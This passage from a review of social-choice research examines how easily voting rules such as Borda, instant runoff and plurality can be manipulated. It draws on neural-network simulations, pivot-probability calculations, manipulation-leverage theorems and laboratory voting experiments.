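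This study doesn't show which effect is stronger with ten candidates. The networks need a separate output for every ranking, so seven candidates would require 5,040 outputs and ten would require millions. Holliday and colleagues planned to overcome this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, so nobody has to mark the best rankings in advance.

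### Is a network's difficulty a voter's difficulty?

The average network trained on roughly 300,000 elections (about 600 rounds of 512), with the best ballots marked in each. No committee member gets such training, but she can reason about the rule. Under Borda, she can quickly think of ranking the strongest rival last, whereas a network has to learn the idea from examples. Experiments in which people vote under Borda test more directly whether voters discover this strategy.

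The networks' failures are also weaker evidence than their successes. A success proves that the poll contained enough information to profit, but a failure may be due either to too little information or to shortcomings in this network and training method. Those shortcomings must at least partly explain the negative averages, because a voter can always avoid a loss by voting sincerely.

The training target may be one source of these losses. It rewards a ballot for how often it is among the best, regardless of how much the voter gains or loses. In the 256-election Borda example, suppose the voter values A at 1, B at 0.99 and C at 0. Burying B is still among her best ballots in 254 elections, but she now gains 0.01 in each of 56 of them and loses a total of 1.99 in the other two. Her average profitability is about −0.006. Burying would still score better on the training target, but a voter maximising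 her expected utility would vote sincerely.

The ideal manipulator has both more information than the network and unlimited computation, so a better baseline would be the most profitable ballot for someone with the same poll. Holliday and colleagues note that one could estimate this for a poll that gives the order of candidates by first-place votes, by generating random profiles and keeping those that match. This method would be hard to use for a poll of margins because there are far too many possible sets of margins. Without this baseline, the gap between a network and the ideal manipulator shows how much profit the voter misses, but not how much of it she could have gained from the same poll with more computation.

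How hard a rule seems to manipulate also depends on which part of the task is tested. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for language models acting as voters who know all the other ballots. The test has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, and half of the elections are manipulable. The paper gives no results for language models, but it calculates that a random ballot succeeds in the manipulable elections 29.9% of the time under instant runoff and 12.8% under Borda.

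By this measure, opportunities are harder to exploit under Borda than under instant runoff, yet the networks did worse under instant runoff. Instant runoff often ignores the lower part of a ballot, so if one ballot works, several tend to, whereas Borda counts every position. The networks therefore probably did worse under instant runoff because it is hard to recognise from a poll when and in which direction to misreport, rather than because few ballots succeed.

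### Ties and assumed preferences

The networks' profits were highest under the uniform utility model, lower under Mallows and lowest under the spatial model. In the spatial model, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. This can't be explained just by the fact that the spatial model usually produces a Condorcet winner, whom all three rules elect. Stable Voting also elects Condorcet winners, but its results were different, and burying can sometimes defeat a Condorcet winner. Holliday and colleagues conclude that opportunities to do this are rare and difficult to learn in the spatial model.

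The relative usefulness of the different polls was largely the same under all three models. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules in an earlier version of the study too, which used over 70,000 networks and only two probability models. Real committees may still differ from all three models. A member who learned to manipulate in one kind of electorate might misjudge another, and the study does not measure how harmful that mistake would be.

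The treatment of ties matters here, as it did in the counts of manipulable profiles. For their main results on instant runoff, Holliday and colleagues used a version that considers every possible elimination when several candidates tie for last place. Anyone who wins after one of these eliminations counts among the tied winners. Another version eliminates all the tied candidates at once. With three candidates and an even number of voters, the choice between the two versions significantly affects how much a single voter can gain.

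The way a voting rule breaks ties can change both the winner and which voters have a reason to misreport. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A, so that B and C tie for the fewest first places. If B and C drop out together, A wins. A B supporter can then gain by putting C first, because B alone would drop out and C would beat A six to four. If the two eliminations are instead tried separately, B wins when C drops out and C wins when B does, so a lottery decides between them. B's supporters can no longer gain by misreporting, but one of A's supporters can make B the certain winner by putting B first, which she prefers to an even chance of B or C.

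Manipulability can depend on whether the number of voters is odd or even. With six candidates, Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10. Two candidates can tie head to head only when the number of voters is even, and Stable Voting leaves fewer such elections tied overall than minimax does, which gives a single voter more power. A committee choosing a rule should therefore look at results for its own size as well as the averages.

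### When the other voters learn too

Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically. Earlier learning studies often included many strategic voters, but let them revise their votes after seeing a provisional result. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (2023) describes one such study, in which voters could all change their votes at the same time and each learned from how highly she ranked the current winner.

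*Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to study one-off elections in which every voter is strategic. Up to 40 voters elect a committee from up to 20 candidates. Each voter can approve any number of candidates, and the voting rules are designed to represent different groups fairly.

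The programs consistently learned to misreport when the voters knew one another's preferences and the researchers had set up an election in which misreporting could benefit a voter. They often withheld approval from their favourite. This can work because some of these rules give less weight to voters who already have a candidate on the committee. If a voter's favourite is going to win anyway, leaving that candidate off her ballot gives her more influence over which other candidates win.

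This behaviour disappeared when the voters knew only their own preferences and the distribution of other voters' preferences. The programs learned to approve only their top few candidates. No voter could gain more than 0.05 in expected utility by departing from this strategy, on a scale where her utilities for all the candidates add up to 1. The ballots were truthful in the sense that nobody approved a candidate while leaving out one she liked better.

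Voters still chose strategically how many candidates to approve, and they typically approved fewer than would have maximised total utility. Bürgermeister and colleagues then simulated requiring voters to approve at least 40% as many candidates as there were seats, rounded down. Across 576 experiments, this raised total utility in about half and lowered it in only 3%. Approval ballots are too different from rankings for us to infer much about Borda or minimax from these figures, but the results support the view that uncertainty removes some manipulations even when every voter is looking for them.

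In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained one network to act as the voting rule and another to choose strategic ballots for about 20% of the voters. Voters scored the candidates instead of ranking them. The strategic voters gained even when they knew only their own preferences, and total welfare fell. Training the two networks against each other made the rule more resistant to manipulation. In many of the tests, new strategic voters trained against the finished rule did no better than those used in its training.

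This protection was unreliable when the strategic voters knew who would win if everyone were truthful. The same information had been surprisingly useful for manipulating instant runoff. Li and colleagues' result supports that finding only loosely, because they studied different ballots, and rules that no electorate uses, but in both cases knowing the likely winner helped a manipulator considerably.

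A program can learn to vote without learning to manipulate. In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025), each simulated voter learns how to divide tokens among public projects, and gets a reward when a project she both favours and voted for wins. She gets nothing from a favoured project that wins without her tokens, so she has a reason to back likely winners even when her vote makes no difference. Her reward therefore doesn't measure whether her ballot improved the result, which is what profitability measures.

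## How much does a voter gain by misreporting?

In the nine-voter election from the first section, the lone C voter can make B win instead of A under plurality. Suppose she values C at 1 and A at 0. Misreporting then gains her 0.9 if she values B at 0.9, but only 0.05 if she values B at 0.05. Counting manipulable profiles gives both cases equal weight, so a rule that often allows trivial gains can look worse than one that occasionally allows large ones.

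Berker and colleagues group measures of manipulability by whether they measure the computation and information that manipulating requires, the gain from it, or its frequency. For gain, they describe an approach by Campbell and Kelly that counts how many places higher the new winner stands in the manipulator's true ranking. By that measure, the C voter gains one place whether she values B at 0.9 or at 0.05.

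The neural-network study avoided this problem by giving voters utilities, but its electorates had at most 21 voters and its polls were always accurate. In a large election, a voter has only an uncertain forecast, so her gain from misreporting is an average over many possible results. Her ballot almost certainly won't affect the result.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

A ballot is pivotal if it decides who wins. A voter's pivot probability for two candidates is the chance, given her beliefs about the other ballots, that her ballot will decide which of them wins.

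The software package *pivotprobs*, by the political scientist Andrew Eggers, includes an example of a plurality election with 15,000 voters. One voter expects A to get 40% of the vote, B 35% and C 25%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points for each share. The package represents her beliefs by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the ways of dividing the vote among the candidates.

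Suppose the voter values C at 1, B at 0.5 and A at 0. Switching her vote from C to B matters in only three situations.

| Situation | Probability | Winner if she votes C | Winner if she votes B | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins unless she votes B | 0.000233 | A | B | +0.5 |
| Her vote decides between B and C | 0.000027 | C | B | −0.5 |
| A wins unless she votes C | 0.000024 | C | A | −1 |

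Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives an expected gain of about 0.000079. If having C win instead of A were worth $10,000 to her, voting for B would be worth 79 cents more than voting for C.

Her gain depends heavily on how much she likes B. If she values B at 0.9, she gains 0.000183 by switching. At 0.2 she gains about 0.000001, 160 times less, and below about 0.196 she does better by voting sincerely. A count of voters with a reason to misreport would give the voters at 0.2 and 0.9 equal weight.

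The gain also depends on how uncertain she is about the vote shares. If she were sure that each voter independently chose A, B or C with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the chance of a tie between A and B would be less than one in a trillion. Her vote therefore has a realistic chance of mattering only if she is unsure of the shares. But too much uncertainty removes the reason to compromise. If each share had a standard deviation of about 14 points, C would more likely be in a deciding tie, and A and B would be less likely to tie. Switching to B would then lose her 0.000028 on average.

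With ten times as many voters and the same beliefs about the shares, every pivot probability would be about ten times smaller, and so would the gain. This affects all rules in roughly the same way, so comparing the rules is more informative than looking at the tiny gains alone.

### Pivotal votes under instant runoff

Under plurality, a pivotal vote for a candidate makes that candidate win, but under instant runoff, ranking one candidate first can also make a different candidate win by changing the order of elimination. Baltz calls this indirect pivotality in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (2025) and illustrates it with invented ballots for Alaska's 2022 US House election.

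| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich | Bye | Palin | Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin | Peltola | Begich | Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola | Bye | Begich | Palin |

Bye loses every tie-break and Palin wins every one. If one more voter stays at home, Bye drops out, then Begich. Palin and Peltola tie at 120,000 votes, and Palin wins the tie-break. If that voter instead ranks Bye first, Begich drops out before Bye. Bye has 60,001 votes to Palin's 60,000, so Palin drops out next, her ballots pass to Peltola, and Peltola wins.

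If the voter's true ranking is Bye, Begich, Palin, Peltola, her sincere ballot elects Peltola, her last choice. If she puts Palin first instead, Palin, her third choice, wins by one vote.

The software package also has an instant runoff example with 15,000 voters, in which the voter expects a close three-way race. She expects 30% of voters to rank the candidates ABC, 5% ACB, 20% BAC, 15% BCA, 10% CAB and 20% CBA. Given the example's pivot probabilities, voters in three of these groups can have a reason to misreport. The table again values each voter's favourite at 1 and her last choice at 0.

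| True ranking | Best misreport | Pays if she values her second choice above | Expected gain if she values it at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.000206 |
| A, C, B | C, A, B | 0.58 | 0.000020 |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 0.81 | 0.000041 |

Voters who rank the candidates C, B, A compromise on B because B would probably beat A in the last round, while C probably wouldn't. Those who rank them A, C, B put C first to get B eliminated, since A has a better chance against C than against B. Those who rank them A, B, C compromise on B because B is more likely than A to beat C. These groups make up 55% of the expected electorate, although many of their members like their second choice too little to gain. In the plurality example, almost nobody could gain except C's supporters, who have an expected 25% of the vote.

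The two examples use different beliefs, so they don't show which rule gives voters the stronger incentive to misreport. Comparing the rules requires applying both to the same voters, in enough electorates to show which kinds of race are typical.

### Plurality and instant runoff in 160 surveys

Eggers and Nowacki (2024) made this comparison in *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting*, using preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters in total. They define a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting as a voter's expected benefit from casting the ballot with the highest expected utility, given her beliefs, instead of her sincere one. The benefit is zero if her sincere ballot is already the best. They calculated this benefit for every voter under both rules, then averaged the results.

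The calculation requires two assumptions about a voter's beliefs, one of which is how precisely she can predict the result. For three-candidate instant runoff elections, the package's *election_event_probs* function includes a method named after Eggers and Nowacki that derives pivot probabilities from Dirichlet beliefs, as in the examples above. A more concentrated Dirichlet distribution represents a voter who is more confident in her forecast.

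The other assumption is how many other voters are strategic. If the voter thinks that some of C's supporters will vote for B, her forecast should give C fewer votes and B more than voters' true preferences suggest. Eggers and Nowacki varied both assumptions, whereas most of the studies in earlier sections assumed that everyone except the manipulators voted sincerely.

When voters have fairly precise beliefs and few others are strategic, the average benefit of misreporting is about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The gap widens when beliefs are less precise and strategic voting is more common.

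When voters have precise beliefs and their opponents vote sincerely, a larger proportion of voters can benefit from misreporting under instant runoff than under plurality on average, and in some electorates the proportion is much larger. But the average gain across all voters is still only about a fifth as large under instant runoff, so the voters who benefit under it must typically gain less than a fifth as much as those who benefit under plurality.

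These small advantages tend to disappear when voters' beliefs become less precise or other voters become more strategic. Compromising helps explain why the rules respond differently to strategic voting by others. Under plurality, each supporter who deserts a third candidate makes that candidate less likely to be in a deciding tie, so the remaining supporters have more reason to desert too. Under instant runoff, voters who put B first to prevent B's elimination make B safer, so others have less reason to do the same.

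Eggers and Nowacki's main analysis keeps voters' preferences the same under both rules, but a different rule might attract new parties or change what voters think of the existing ones. In further tests they allowed the rule to affect preferences or the number of parties, and their main conclusions held.

Baltz's simulations are compatible with the fivefold gap, although Baltz takes them to suggest that plurality and instant runoff offer similar opportunities for strategic voting. In simplified electorates with the same preferences under both rules, a ballot was about equally likely to be pivotal under each. But those probabilities compare casting a ballot with staying at home, and a sincere ballot can also be pivotal. Voters can therefore have the same influence under two rules but need an insincere ballot to use it well more often under one of them.

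For a national election in which voters follow the polls, expected benefit is the most informative of the measures covered so far, because it combines the chance of changing the result with what the change is worth. However, it assumes that a voter can work out her best ballot from her forecast without effort. This is easier under plurality than under instant runoff, so the comparison, if anything, understates plurality's disadvantage. The result covers only these two rules, not Borda or minimax.

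### Measuring a misreport in honest votes

Berker and colleagues propose their own measure, which doesn't need utilities. They imagine a voter who could either misreport or drive like-minded neighbours to the polling station to cast the same sincere ballot as hers. A rule's manipulation leverage is the number of extra sincere ballots needed to guarantee her a result at least as good as the one from her best misreport, in any election with a given number of voters.

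Their example has four candidates and works for various numbers of voters. With 13 voters, the rankings are as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 5 | D | C | B | A |

Under Borda, D wins with 27 points to C's 26, B's 17 and A's 8. D is the first voter's last choice. If she submits the ranking C, A, B, D instead of her true one, C gains two points and wins 28 to 27. Two extra copies of her true ranking would also make C win, since each gives C one point and D none. With only one extra copy, C and D would tie.

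Under instant runoff, sincere voting eliminates A, then C, and D beats B by nine votes to four. The same misreport again elects C. A is still eliminated first, but B goes next, and B's ballots pass to C, who beats D by seven to six. Extra copies of the voter's honest ballot now help much less, because they count for A and can't help C until A is eliminated. D still wins with one copy, and can win with two to 11 if ties go against the voter. She needs 12 copies to be sure of a better result, because A then has 13 of the 25 first places.

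The misreport is therefore worth two extra honest votes under Borda and 12 under instant runoff, although it changes the winner from D to C under both.

Extra honest votes can even do harm. In another of Berker and colleagues' instant runoff examples, with 27 voters and five candidates, a voter's misreport elects her third choice instead of her fourth. Adding two to six extra copies of her sincere ballot elects her second choice. But eight to 18 copies elect her last choice, because her favourite now survives long enough for her second choice to be eliminated first. From 20 copies on, her favourite wins. Because of such cases, Berker and colleagues count a number of copies as enough only if every larger number is also enough.

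### The worst case for each rule

The table shows manipulation leverage for n voters and m candidates. Some of the exact formulas hold only for certain numbers of voters or for at least four candidates.

| Rule | Leverage | With 1,001 voters and 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Minimax | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | About 750 |
| Two-round runoff, instant runoff, Black | n − 1 | 1,000 |
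| Antiplurality | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Under Borda with m candidates, a voter gains no more by misreporting than she would from m − 2 extra copies of her sincere ballot. Suppose a misreport makes X win instead of W, and she prefers X to W. Her sincere ballot already gives X at least one point more than W, and no ballot can give X more than m − 1 points more, so the misreport improves X's position relative to W by at most m − 2 points. Each extra sincere ballot improves it by at least one point, so m − 2 of them do at least as well. They also can't help a candidate she likes less than X to overtake X, because each ballot gives that candidate fewer points than X.

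The worst case for plurality is a voter whose favourite has no other support while two other candidates are nearly level. If one of 13 voters supports A, six support B and six support C, with ties going to C, the A voter can elect B by voting for B. To do at least as well honestly, she needs six extra copies of her ballot, which raise A from one vote to seven. She never needs many more copies than half the number of voters, because a single vote can decide between two candidates only if neither has more than about half the total.

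Under instant runoff and Black's rule, n − 1 extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot are always enough to match what she could gain by misreporting, because she and her copies then form a majority and elect her favourite. In the worst case, all n − 1 are needed. Under antiplurality, no number of copies is always enough, because a ballot gives one point to every candidate except the one ranked last. If everyone ranks A first and B second, and B wins ties, a voter can elect A by putting B last. Extra sincere ballots would leave A and B tied, so B would still win.

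### No fair rule can guarantee less than Borda

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election can guarantee leverage below Borda's value of m − 2 for electorates of every size. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that leverage can't be zero under a reasonable rule with three or more candidates. Under the new theorem, the lowest possible guarantee also rises with the number of candidates.

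The condition that every candidate can win is essential. Without this condition, a rule could apply Borda to three fixed candidates and ignore the rest, which would give a leverage of 1 however many candidates were on the ballot.

The theorem is about a limit that holds for all electorate sizes, so another rule can still do better in a small group. When a board of nine chooses among 12 candidates, plurality has a leverage of 4, while Borda's limit is 10. Berker and colleagues prove that when the number of voters is a multiple of four, no other points rule has a lower leverage than the better of these two.

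A limit that doesn't depend on the number of voters is also useful when everyone can add honest votes. Take three voters who rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and give each of them k extra copies of her ballot if she votes sincerely. If all three do, each of these rankings appears k + 1 times. Suppose C, the first voter's last choice, then wins. If she instead gives up her extra copies and submits B, C, A, that ranking has k + 2 ballots against k + 1 for C, A, B. B then wins under any rule that elects a majority's favourite, however large k is.

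Under Borda with three candidates, one extra copy of each sincere voter's ballot is enough to remove any gain from misreporting. If the first voter tries the same misreport, C still wins, with 7 points to B's 6. With m candidates, if every sincere voter's ballot gets m − 2 extra copies, no voter can do better by misreporting than by voting sincerely, whatever the others do.

### Why Borda does best on this measure

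Green-Armytage found Borda among the rules most vulnerable to strategic voting, and the neural networks learned to exploit it easily. Borda's low leverage is consistent with those results because leverage compares a misreport with an honest vote. Under Borda, an honest ballot helps every candidate against everyone ranked below that candidate, so a few honest ballots can have as much effect as one misreport. Under plurality, an honest vote for a hopeless candidate achieves nothing, so even a modest misreport can be worth hundreds of honest votes.

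A misreport worth only a few honest votes can still do great damage if many people use it. Suppose 800 of 1,001 voters rank five candidates B, A, C, D, E and the other 201 rank them A, B, C, D, E. Borda elects B, with 3,803 points to A's 3,204. If the 201 voters all rank B last, B falls to 3,200 points and A wins, although 80% of voters put B first. Each manipulator gives A four more points than B instead of one, as much as four honest voters with the same preferences would. Under plurality or instant runoff, the 201 voters could not stop B from winning, because a majority ranks B first.

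Borda could not have such low leverage if it always followed the majority. Berker and colleagues prove that, with an odd number n of voters, leverage is at least (n − 1)/2 under any rule that treats voters alike and follows the majority whenever they submit only two different rankings. Such rules include every Condorcet-consistent rule, instant runoff and Coombs.

Leverage describes only the single worst profile, so it makes that sacrifice look larger than it is. Plurality's 500 extra votes arise only when two candidates are almost exactly tied and the voter's favourite has almost no other support. Expected benefit can mislead in the other direction, because it can be low even if a few voters in unusual elections could gain a great deal.

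Berker and colleagues argue that Borda gives voters only a weak incentive to manipulate when information is scarce and they can look for like-minded voters instead. Their argument relies on manipulation taking effort. But in the nine-voter election, burying a rival under Borda was a good bet for a voter who knew only the first places, and it took almost no calculation. A voter who can manipulate that easily has no reason to put effort into getting like-minded people to vote instead.

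The measure is more useful where people can acquire extra votes. Berker and colleagues mention corporate elections, in which a shareholder can buy more shares, and blockchain systems that give people votes in proportion to their holdings. Suppose shareholders are voting on five proposals, and working out a good misreport would cost a small shareholder more than buying three more votes. Under Borda, she can buy the votes, rank the proposals sincerely and be sure of doing at least as well as she would by misreporting. Under instant runoff, she might have to buy as many votes as all the other shareholders have combined for the same guarantee.

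## Do people in voting experiments find the profitable ballot?

Researchers can't tell from an ordinary ballot whether the voter misreported, because only she knows her true ranking. Experimenters solve this by paying participants according to who wins. If a participant earns $40 when A wins, $30 when B wins and $20 when C wins, her true ranking is A, B, C, provided she cares only about the money. Any other ranking she submits is insincere. An experimenter who also controls the other ballots can count the election once for every ranking she might have submitted and see which one, sincere or insincere, would have earned her the most.

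### What Borda voters do with information

Neural networks manipulated Borda easily, even from a poll. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested 144 people, mostly undergraduates, in committees of three with four candidates. Each ballot gave the candidates 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank. One member, who ranked the candidates A, B, C, D, received extra information. The other two ranked them B, A, C, D and C, B, A, D.

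If everyone votes sincerely, B wins with 10 points to A's 9 and C's 8. The informed member can elect A by submitting the ranking A, D, C, B, which leaves A with 9 points and B and C with 8 each. She earned €1.50 more if A won than if B did, and €1.80 less if C won.

Every participant took the informed role once. Half of them learned only the other members' preferences, and the rest also saw those members' ballots. In a later control experiment, 96 new participants knew only their own preferences.

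| What the voter knew | Insincere ballots | Successful manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own preferences | 19% | Not reported |
| Everyone's preferences | 76% | 14% |
| Everyone's preferences and the other two ballots | 61% | About half of those possible |

The 14% is the share of ballots that would have elected A if the other two members had been sincere.

People who learned the others' preferences misreported far more often, but mostly not in the profitable way. In 47% of cases they put B, their second choice, first. B would have won anyway if the others voted sincerely, so this only widened B's lead from one point to three. Many said they wanted to avoid a bad result.

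They had some reason to be cautious, because burying B leaves A only one point ahead, and one unexpected ballot could elect C. However, the uninformed members voted sincerely 63% to 75% of the time, depending on which rounds and ballots are counted. If they voted at random the rest of the time, burying B would have gained roughly €0.60 to €0.90 on average. Participants couldn't know those percentages, and most declined a favourable gamble. Borda's vulnerability to a voter with partial information therefore depends partly on her willingness to take such gambles.

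Kube and Puppe also varied the payments so that either A's victory or B's would pay all three members equally. This made no significant difference, so concern about inequality doesn't seem to explain the missed opportunities.

They treat the success rate of about one half as an upper bound for real elections, which are more complicated. That seems too strong, because participants were informed only once and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

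### Instant runoff produces mistakes, not sincerity

Some supporters of instant runoff argue that its tactics are so hard to work out that voters will give up and rank the candidates sincerely. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, tested this with 104 participants in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant voted alongside three computerised voters whose ballots she could see. She faced six elections, three with three candidates and three with four, and voted twice in each under both instant runoff and Borda. She earned 40 Canadian dollars if her favourite won, and $10 less for each place lower the winner stood in her ranking. Everyone had to pass a test on the rule before voting.

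In one election, the computerised voters submitted B, A, C twice and C, A, B once, and the participant's true ranking was A, B, C. Under Borda, a sincere ballot leaves A and B tied, while burying B by submitting A, C, B elects A. Participants found this ballot 48% of the time. Under instant runoff, the sincere ballot is the best one because it gives A a one-in-four chance of winning after random tie-breaks. Only 25% of participants submitted it, while 57% submitted B, A, C, which gives B an immediate majority.

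The table covers each participant's first attempt at all six elections. The figures for random, sincere and best ballots come from counting the elections under every possible ballot.

| | Instant runoff | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best ballots submitted | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Best ballots expected from random voting | 19% | 12% |
| Sincere ballots submitted | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Average earnings from the best ballots | $25.94 | $34.17 |
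| Average earnings from sincere ballots | $24.27 | $28.33 |
| Average earnings of participants | $23.21 | $28.33 |

Participants had more trouble finding a best ballot under instant runoff, even though more of the possible ballots were best. They submitted those ballots almost as often in elections where those ballots were not best (34.4%), which suggests that many of their successes were luck. The corresponding figure under Borda was 20.4%.

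Participants still voted insincerely under instant runoff, despite its difficulty. Their most common response was to swap their top two candidates, which they did in 38.5% of ballots, compared with 28.0% under Borda. Dellis and Kröger call this habit "lifting" and note that it resembles compromising under plurality. Some participants instead followed the computerised voters. The ranking closest to those voters' ballots was never the best choice, but 23.4% of ballots under instant runoff and 22.4% under Borda matched it. These figures overlap with those for lifting because the two habits produce the same ballot in one of the six elections.

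In the three elections where a sincere ballot was among the best under instant runoff, about three-quarters of participants submitted a worse one. Across all six elections, they would have earned about a dollar more by always voting sincerely. Under Borda, their gains from successful manipulation offset their losses from mistakes, so they earned the same as they would have by voting sincerely.

These results support the earlier worry that voters can cast many insincere ballots even under a rule that is hard to manipulate successfully. They don't show how often this happens in real instant runoff elections. Dellis and Kröger chose elections in which the participant's ballot mattered, and with only four voters there were many ties, which made instant runoff results more random than they would be in a large electorate. The best ballots also earned only $1.67 more than sincere ones under instant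 runoff, compared with $5.83 more under Borda, so participants may have found fewer of them under instant runoff partly because they had less reason to look.

People with better numerical skills were more likely to find the best ballot under Borda, but not under instant runoff, where people with a graduate degree did better. Only two of the 104 participants found a best ballot on every first attempt. They took 170 seconds on average under instant runoff and 81 under Borda.

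An older experiment gives less support to the idea that complexity prevents strategic voting. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* (Herzberg and Wilson, 1988) studied votes taken one after another on a list of proposals, where a voter may need to oppose a proposal she likes to get a better final result. Participants knew in advance how the computerised voters would vote, and the experimenters made the problem harder by lengthening the list. Strategic votes were fairly uncommon. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports that strategic voting in this experiment seemed most common at intermediate list lengths, rather than declining steadily as the list grew.

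### When voters follow strategic advice

Van der Straeten and colleagues ran larger elections with 734 participants in France and Canada. Groups of 21 or about 63 people chose among five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant had a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus her distance from the winner. Everyone knew how the positions were distributed. Each group held four elections in a row under the same rule, with the results announced after each one.

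The experimenters compared the votes with several models. The sincere model predicts a vote for the nearest candidate. In the strategic model, the voter has nearly correct expectations about the other ballots and maximises her expected earnings. The simpler top-two and top-three models predict a vote for the nearest of the two or three leading candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, counting only cases where the model predicted a vote for a single candidate.

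| Model | Plurality, first election | Plurality, fourth election | Two-round runoff, first election | Two-round runoff, fourth election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 68.7 | 44.7 | 74.3 | 54.9 |
| Strategic | 53.8 | 86.7 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Top two | 49.7 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 67.1 |
| Top three | 67.5 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 75.6 |

By the fourth plurality election, most people voted as the strategic model predicted, which nearly always meant choosing whichever of the two leading candidates they preferred. Under two-round runoff, they abandoned hopeless candidates but often missed subtler tactics, so the top-three model predicted their votes better than the strategic model did.

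For example, a participant at position 7 earns 19 if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the candidate at 10 wins and 13 if the candidate at 14 wins. The centrist at 10 would beat either of the others in the second round, while a toss-up between the candidates at 6 and 14 would earn her 16 on average. She should therefore help the centrist reach the second round, even though the candidate at 6 is closer to her and has a good chance of getting there. When strategic advice conflicted with sincere voting under two-round runoff, moderates like her followed the advice in only 17 of 91 cases. Participants near the ends of the line, who usually only had to abandon an extreme candidate with no chance, followed it in 32 of 43.

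The approval elections, with 126 participants, suggest that voters can handle five candidates if the advice is simple. A strategic voter approves everyone she prefers to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the main challenger. This rule correctly predicted 87% of decisions about whether to approve a candidate.

In the instant runoff elections, 84 participants ranked about 91% of pairs of candidates sincerely. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% of sincere ballots in Dellis and Kröger's experiment, because it counts pairs rather than whole ballots. Five candidates form ten pairs, so a 91% rate allows for an average of nearly one swapped pair per ballot, which is what lifting produces. The participants also knew much less about one another's ballots than those in Dellis and Kröger's experiment did. Van der Straeten and colleagues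 didn't calculate the best ballots under instant runoff, so their results don't show how many of the sincere rankings were mistakes.

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, approval and Borda. Plurality had the highest share of votes that were best responses to the other voters and also the highest share of sincere votes, while Borda had the lowest share of both. Voters who usually choose the best response need not misreport often, because the sincere vote is often the best one. Dellis and Kröger note that many of the Borda votes in Bassi's experiment were neither sincere nor strategic.

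The experiments therefore don't give a single ranking of all the rules by difficulty. People did better under plurality than under Borda in Bassi's study, and better under Borda than under instant runoff in Dellis and Kröger's, but voters had different information in the two studies. None of the experiments tested minimax or Split Cycle, the rules that best resisted manipulation by the neural networks.

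### Voting for the leader of the poll

Compromising under plurality is easy to understand, and many people do it even when they have almost nothing to gain. In *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, Tal, Meir and Gal (2015) recruited 134 people online for 2,379 plurality elections with three candidates. Participants saw a poll, cast one vote and earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice did and nothing otherwise. A computer drew the other votes at random in proportion to the poll results. Each election had 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters.

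Some participants almost always voted for their favourite, and a few seemed to click at random. Among the rest, in electorates of 1,009, 64% voted for their second choice when the poll had their favourite last and their second choice in the middle, and 73% did so when their second choice was leading. Voting for the second choice could help in both cases, but it hardly ever did. Even with 103 voters, the chance of a tie between the leaders was only about 0.9% in a typical poll, so the expected gain from voting this way was at most about a twentieth of a cent.

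The same participants also misreported when doing so could not raise their earnings. When their favourite was second in the poll, about 30% voted for someone else, usually the leader. This lowers a voter's expected earnings, because it takes a vote away from a favourite who could still win. About 5% of all votes went to the participant's least-preferred candidate, which never helps under plurality. A small group of participants who seemed to vote at random cast most of these votes.

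Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, looked for a rule of thumb that would explain such choices. They collected over 14,000 votes from 520 new participants in similar elections and also used data from earlier experiments. Their model gives each candidate a score of

u^α × A^(2−α),

where u is the candidate's value to the voter, A is a measure of how well the candidate is doing in the poll, and α describes the voter. (The full version adds a small constant to u so that it is never zero.) A voter with α = 2 always chooses her favourite, one with α = 0 always chooses the leader, and most fall somewhere between.

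The model predicted individual votes better than expected-utility maximisation, even when Fairstein and colleagues let the expected-utility voters misjudge how likely their votes were to matter. A voter who maximises expected utility considers the chance of each possible tie. The model considers only each candidate's popularity and value, so it can explain why people leave a competitive favourite for the leader. However, it was wrong in 36% to 47% of cases where the voter's last choice led the poll and her favourite came last, which is when compromising is most useful. People facing that poll often voted for their favourite, but also often for their second or last choice.

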